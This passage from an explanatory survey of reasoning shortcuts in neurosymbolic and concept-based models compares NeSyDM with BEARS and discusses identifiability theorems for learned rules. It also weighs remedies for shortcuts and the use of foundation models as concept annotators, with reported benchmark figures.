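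van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, proved that the problem is general. An independent network can mix several readings of an input only if they fix some concepts and include every possible combination of the others. This happens when the labels determine some concepts fully and give no information about the rest, which is rare in practical tasks.

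They also tested this on XOR with images of the digits 0 and 1. All 20 networks that predicted the digits independently learned to predict the labels, but 11 of them swapped the digits. A network that predicted both digits jointly could instead give the correct reading and the swapped one 50% each, but it did so only with a training loss that rewarded spreading probability over all the readings that fit the label. That loss lowered its concept ECE from 45.0 to 6.6 on a scale of 0 to 100.

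Håkan Karlsson Faronius and Pedro Zuidberg Dos Martires had argued earlier in 2025 that independence is not a problem, and shown a task on which a more flexible network learned worse concepts than an independent one. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts, so a network has no ambiguity to express. Their own experiments confirm, though, that flexibility can lower concept accuracy. On that task, the independent network reached a concept accuracy of 99.9%, while the joint network with the new loss reached 75.7%. A network that predicted the digits one after the other reached 88.8%, and was also fairly well calibrated on XOR.

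### A diffusion model as an alternative

NeSyDM also predicts concepts in sequence. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* as a single-model alternative to BEARS. It starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them over several steps, with each step depending on the concepts already revealed. In the driving example, it might first sample "red light" or "no red light" with equal probability. If it samples "no red light", it can then give "pedestrian" a probability of 1. Each step treats the hidden concepts as independent, so existing fast methods still work, but the full sequence can express the 50/50 split without ever producing "neither".

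The training loss has three parts: recovering hidden concepts, recovering labels, and spreading probability over different concept combinations. The third part has a conditional version, which spreads probability only over combinations that fit the label, and an unconditional version, which ignores the label. The conditional version requires a compact representation of the rules, which is not always available. To predict a label, the model draws several concept combinations, applies the rules to each, and takes the most common answer.

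The table compares both versions with BEARS, using DeepProbLog for the ensemble members. All values are on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Task and measure | BEARS | NeSyDM, conditional | NeSyDM, unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNAdd-Half, concept ECE | 36.8 | 4.6 | 37.9 |
| MNAdd-Half, concept accuracy | 43.3 | 71.2 | 79.4 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, concept ECE | 28.8 | 2.6 | 20.9 |
| MNAdd-EvenOdd, concept accuracy | 0.5 | 20.3 | 0.4 |
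| BDD-OIA, concept ECE | 16.0 | – | 18.9 |
| BDD-OIA, concept F1 | 19.3 | – | 18.5 |
| BDD-OIA, label F1 | 60.8 | – | 61.7 |

The conditional version is far better calibrated than BEARS on both digit tasks. The unconditional version has no such clear lead, and on real driving images BEARS is slightly ahead on concepts and slightly behind on labels. These BDD-OIA scores are not comparable with those in the BEARS paper, which gives a concept ECE of 0.58, or 58 on this scale. NeSyDM's main practical advantage may be that it can handle large problems, as it solved a path-planning task with 900 concepts. Developers also do not have to choose a number of ensemble members.

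NeSyDM's higher concept accuracy on MNAdd-Half might not carry over to another task. The training labels fit all three readings of the digits equally well, so the model's bias toward the correct one must come from how it is built and trained.

### What agreement between models can and cannot show

BEARS does not correct the concepts. On MNAdd-Half, DeepProbLog's concept accuracy was 43% both with and without it. The model also got only 6% of sums right in both cases on digit pairs missing from the training data. But with BEARS, its confidence in those sums was much closer to its accuracy, with a label ECE of 0.39 instead of 0.92. A user still cannot tell from a 50/50 split which of the two readings is correct.

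Disagreement between ensemble members is a useful warning, but it can have causes other than reasoning shortcuts. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, plain DeepProbLog got only 71% of sums of the kind seen in training right, so some disagreement between such models could come from incomplete learning.

Agreement is even weaker evidence, because all the members may have learned the same shortcut. In the XOR experiment, 55% of the independent networks swapped the digits. If five such networks were trained separately, the chance that all five would swap the digits and agree on a wrong answer is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. The disagreement term in BEARS makes this less likely, but if its weight is poorly chosen, the members can still learn the same shortcut. A small ensemble also cannot cover every fitting map. MNAdd-EvenOdd has 36, and the BEARS ensemble for it had five members. To confirm that the concepts are right,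 developers need annotated examples or a proof that only the intended concepts fit the data.

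## When do labels determine the right concepts, and what helps when they do not?

Such a proof has to cover more possibilities when people do not supply the rules. Concept-based models learn both their concepts and the rules for inferring labels from them using the same labels. In a concept-bottleneck model, for example, a network predicts the concepts and a simple layer of learned weights turns them into a label. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues extended the theory of shortcuts to these models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (NeurIPS 2025), and proved that labels alone determine both the concepts and the rules under a certain condition.

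### What counts as correct

When a model learns its own rules, the names of its concepts don't matter. One of the researchers' models learned to add handwritten digits but used "0" for 4, "1" for 3 and "7" for 0. Its rules matched these names, so "0" + "0" = 8 and "0" + "1" = 7. Each digit had its own name, so the model worked as well as one with the usual names, and the researchers could translate its concepts by comparing them with annotated digits.

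A model like this has the intended semantics. Its concept map α and its learned rules β satisfy

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β\*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c))).

Here P may reorder the concepts (for example, by swapping the left and right digits), ψ renames the values of each concept one-to-one, and β\* is the correct set of rules. The learned rules undo the renaming and reordering and then apply β\*, so the model gives the right label for every combination of concepts, including those missing from the training data.

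A model has learned a joint reasoning shortcut if it fits the training labels perfectly but its concepts, its rules, or both lack the intended semantics.

The researchers' main example is a task in which the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd (1) or even (0). The training data contain no pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second. A model can then reduce each digit to its parity, 0 for even and 1 for odd, and subtract the second from the first:

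| Pair | In training? | Correct label | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | Yes | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Odd, odd | Yes | 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Odd, even | Yes | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Even, odd | No | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The model labels every training example correctly and every missing pair incorrectly. A model with the correct rule could also reduce digits to their parity, but it would still label the missing pairs correctly, because 0 + 1 is odd. When a model learns the rules too, a hidden error in its concepts can therefore lead to wrong labels.

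### Counting joint shortcuts

The earlier counting formula carries over if it counts pairs of a concept map and a set of rules:

joint shortcuts = #{(α, β) : β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the training data} − C

C is the number of pairs with the intended semantics. For XOR on two bits, the model now also chooses a label for each of the four combinations it can predict. If it labels j of them 0 and the rest 1, then j² × (4 − j)² concept maps fit. Summing over all 16 rule tables gives 4 × 9 + 6 × 16 + 4 × 9 = 168 pairs. Eight of them have the intended semantics, because the model may swap the two bits and flip either or both. That leaves 160 joint shortcuts, compared with 15 when the rule is fixed.

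For the parity task with digits from 0 to 4 and no missing pairs, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 ordinary shortcuts and about 100,000 joint ones. (A count by hand gives these figures for the four digits 0 to 3 instead.) But most of the joint shortcuts differ only in rules that the model never uses. If an extractor outputs only two of four digits, it uses 4 of the 16 entries in the rule table. The other 12 can take any value, so 2¹² = 4,096 tables produce the same behavior. Without these duplicates, the researchers' estimate falls to about 127, roughly twice the number of ordinary shortcuts. The gap widens with more digits, and with eight there are about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and 4.2 million distinct joint ones.

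### When labels are enough

The main theorem states that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the labels as well as possible has the intended semantics. Like the original count, it assumes that the input reveals the concepts and that the concepts determine the label.

It also needs a third assumption, extremality, because the count covers only models that are certain of their concepts. Under extremality, a model cannot become more confident in a label by splitting probability between concepts that lead to different labels. For example, if DeepProbLog gives the digits (0, 1) a probability of 70% and (0, 2) a probability of 30%, it gives the sum 1 a probability of 70%, whereas certainty about either pair would give one sum 100%. A perfect fit requires 100% for the correct label, so such a split is never optimal. Without extremality, a model could fit the labels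 perfectly with a split that the count leaves out.

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss satisfy extremality. Concept-bottleneck models satisfy it only if their weights make each label prediction sharp enough. In one trained model, the condition held for 95% of the tested pairs of concept combinations and was violated by at most 0.0014 in the rest.

Addition with all 100 digit pairs meets the theorem's condition if the same network reads both digits. If the network gave 3 and 5 the same name, it would give the same sum for 3 + 3 and 5 + 5, and one of the two would be wrong. Every digit therefore needs its own name, and the 100 labeled pairs then determine the whole rule table. In the parity task, 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 are both even, so the network can merge 3 and 5 without getting any labels wrong.

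### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several models on both tasks, with all digit pairs in the training data. They matched each model's concepts to the true ones as well as possible before scoring them. To score the learned rules, they fed in the correct concepts under the model's own names and checked the resulting labels. The table shows F1 scores from 0 to 1:

| Model | Addition: labels / concepts / rules | Parity: labels / concepts / rules |
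|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 / 0.99 / – | 0.99 / 0.43 / – |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.09 / 0.54 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.96 / 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.07 / 0.52 |
| DeepProbLog, rules learned | 0.91 / 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.07 / 0.50 |
| BEARS, rules learned | 0.76 / 0.87 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.30 / 0.36 |

In line with the theory, most models learned good concepts and rules for addition, where no joint shortcut exists, and none did for parity. A model gets a concept score of 0.07 if it labels every even digit as the same even digit and every odd digit as the same odd digit. Those two digits each have an F1 of 1/3, and the other eight have an F1 of 0. The researchers attribute such results to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to settle on the simplest solution that works.

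The concept-bottleneck model succeeded on addition partly because of an extra training term that encourages it to use all its concepts. Without this term, the label score stayed at 0.98, but the concept score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37. The theorem applies only when the model fits the labels perfectly, so a model with a nearly perfect fit can still have poor concepts, even on a task without shortcuts.

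On a version of CLEVR, a data set of rendered 3D objects, the concept-bottleneck model scored 0.99 on labels, 0.19 on concepts and 0.01 on rules. On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, it scored 0.62 on labels, 0.43 on concepts and 0.42 on rules. Some of the concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes rather than reasoning shortcuts, as in the 2023 tests on BDD-OIA.

The researchers also trained the concept-bottleneck model on the parity task without (even, odd) pairs. In some runs they supervised the concepts, the rules or both. To supervise the rules, they fed correct digits into the inference layer and trained it to output the correct label.

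| Supervision | Label F1, pairs seen in training | Label F1, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Rules only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Concepts and rules | 0.97 | 0.97 |

All the missing pairs have odd sums, so a score of 0.01 means the model almost always predicted "even". Concept supervision helped only partly, because identifying the digits is not enough to label a kind of pair that was absent from training. It is more surprising that rule supervision failed, since the correct rule gives the right label for the missing pairs even if the model identifies only each digit's parity. Either the supervision left out the missing pairs or the model did not learn the rules it was trained on. Even with both kinds of supervision, the learned rules scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs, and results varied widely between runs.

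### BEARS with learned rules

The researchers adapted BEARS to this setting by letting the first ensemble member learn both concepts and rules. They then froze the rules and used them to train the other members' concept extractors. On parity, this raised the concept score from 0.07 to 0.30 and reduced concept collapse (the share of possible concept values that a model never uses) from 0.80 to 0.22. On addition, which has no shortcuts to reveal, it lowered the label score from 0.91 to 0.76.

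Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the loss to a trade-off with calibration, but they report no calibration error for these runs, so it is unclear whether the ensemble was uncertain about the right concepts. Because all members share the first member's rules, their disagreement can reveal doubtful concepts but not doubtful rules. On the parity task with missing pairs, the ensemble's concept score was only 0.07.

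### Comparing the remedies

In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues compare remedies for models whose rules are given. Multi-task learning trains one extractor on several tasks that share concepts. Prototypes are the few labeled examples per concept that Andolfi and Giunchiglia used. Contrastive learning trains a network to predict the same concepts for altered copies of an image and different concepts for different images. Entropy maximization trains a network to spread its predictions over all concepts.

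| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost or requirement | Guaranteed to reduce the count? | Did it prevent all shortcuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept supervision | Training goal | Annotated concepts | Yes | Yes on digits, Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR; no on BDD-OIA |
| Multi-task learning | Rules | Labels for more tasks | Yes | Yes on digits |
| Prototypes | Training goal | A few annotated examples per concept | Yes, if concepts form separate clusters | Yes on digits, Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR; no on BDD-OIA |
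| Reconstruction | Training goal | A decoder network | Yes | Yes on digits |
| Contrastive learning | Training goal | Alterations that preserve the concepts | No | Not tested |
| Entropy maximization | Training goal | Very little | No | No on BDD-OIA |
| Processing objects separately | Learnable maps | Inputs that split into objects | Yes | No on Kandinsky patterns |

A remedy marked "yes" in the last column can still fail on some tasks of that kind. Reconstruction, for instance, still allows swaps. The overview lists separate processing as untested on digits, although the group tested it there in 2023. No remedy has prevented all shortcuts on BDD-OIA, the only real-world data set in the comparison.

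Multi-task learning depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If a model is trained on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and must also say whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Marconato and colleagues recommend adding the product instead. The model can then still swap 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, because this changes neither the sums nor the products, although they state that only the correct reading remains. To exclude both misreadings, the model would need all three tasks.

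Another option that takes little effort is to add a rule, for example that a red and a green light never appear together. This can stop a driving model from confusing pedestrians with red lights, as long as the data include pedestrians at green lights. Adding rules does not help with addition tasks, because there are no further rules to add.

Concept supervision is the most direct remedy, and it worked well in the 2024 active-learning experiment with BEARS, but the group's later papers describe its limits. In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues pointed out that correct concepts do not guarantee correct learned rules. For instance, if two concepts always occur together in the training data, the rules can rely on either one. In 2026, Marconato and colleagues called concept supervision "neither cheap nor perfect", because a flexible network can learn the annotated combinations and still misread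 the others. In the worst case, people would have to annotate every combination, which for BDD-OIA means about 2.1 million, far more than the number of images in its training set. Processing objects separately reduces the annotation needed, since a network that has learned to read a 3 in one pair of digits can then read it in any other.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested three remedies that need no annotations (reconstruction, entropy maximization and contrastive learning) on models that learn their rules. On the parity task, none of them improved the concept or rule scores, whether used separately or together. Contrastive learning did keep the model from merging digits, but a model that keeps digits apart can still misidentify them.

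According to Bortolotti and colleagues, Navita Goyal, Hal Daumé III and colleagues, also at NeurIPS 2025, proved that a variant of the concept-bottleneck model can recover the intended concepts from labels using a sparsity penalty, which favors solutions with many zeros. But Bortolotti and colleagues expect that adding such a penalty to their own concept-bottleneck model on BDD-OIA would make it merge more concepts.

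### Taking concepts from foundation models

Developers could also avoid learning concepts from labels. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) propose prompting a foundation model, a large model trained on general data, to name the concepts in each input. A conventional program then applies the rules. The foundation model does not learn its concepts from the task's labels, so it cannot learn a shortcut from ambiguous rules.

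Stein and colleagues compared the best prompted system with the best trained one on five data sets. Prompting was 39 percentage points more accurate on questions about family relationships and 15 points more accurate on CLEVR. Training was ahead by 11 points on sums of five digits, 25 on handwritten arithmetic and 31 on identifying plants from their leaves.

Some of the trained systems' lead came from wrong concepts. The researchers looked at cases that the trained system Scallop got right and the prompted system got wrong. Scallop's concepts were correct in only 16% of these cases for leaves, 14% for CLEVR and none for family relationships. Stein and colleagues call this "symbol hallucination". The term covers reasoning shortcuts, but also cases where the rules are faulty and only wrong concepts lead to the right answer. (The 2026 overview describes it as a failure of prompted language models,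 but Stein and colleagues found it in trained networks.)

Marconato and colleagues agree that general training may work like concept supervision and multi-task learning combined, because a model must distinguish colors and shapes to match millions of images with their captions. But they warn against using foundation models as annotators without checks, citing two 2025 studies in which such models failed to recognize some basic visual concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues add that wrong annotations could themselves cause joint shortcuts.

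The evidence on both sides is dated. Stein and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which much stronger models have since replaced. In their tests, larger models usually came closer to the trained systems or outperformed them, so newer models may have narrowed the gaps. Better annotations would still not determine which rules a model learns, as the parity experiment with missing pairs showed.
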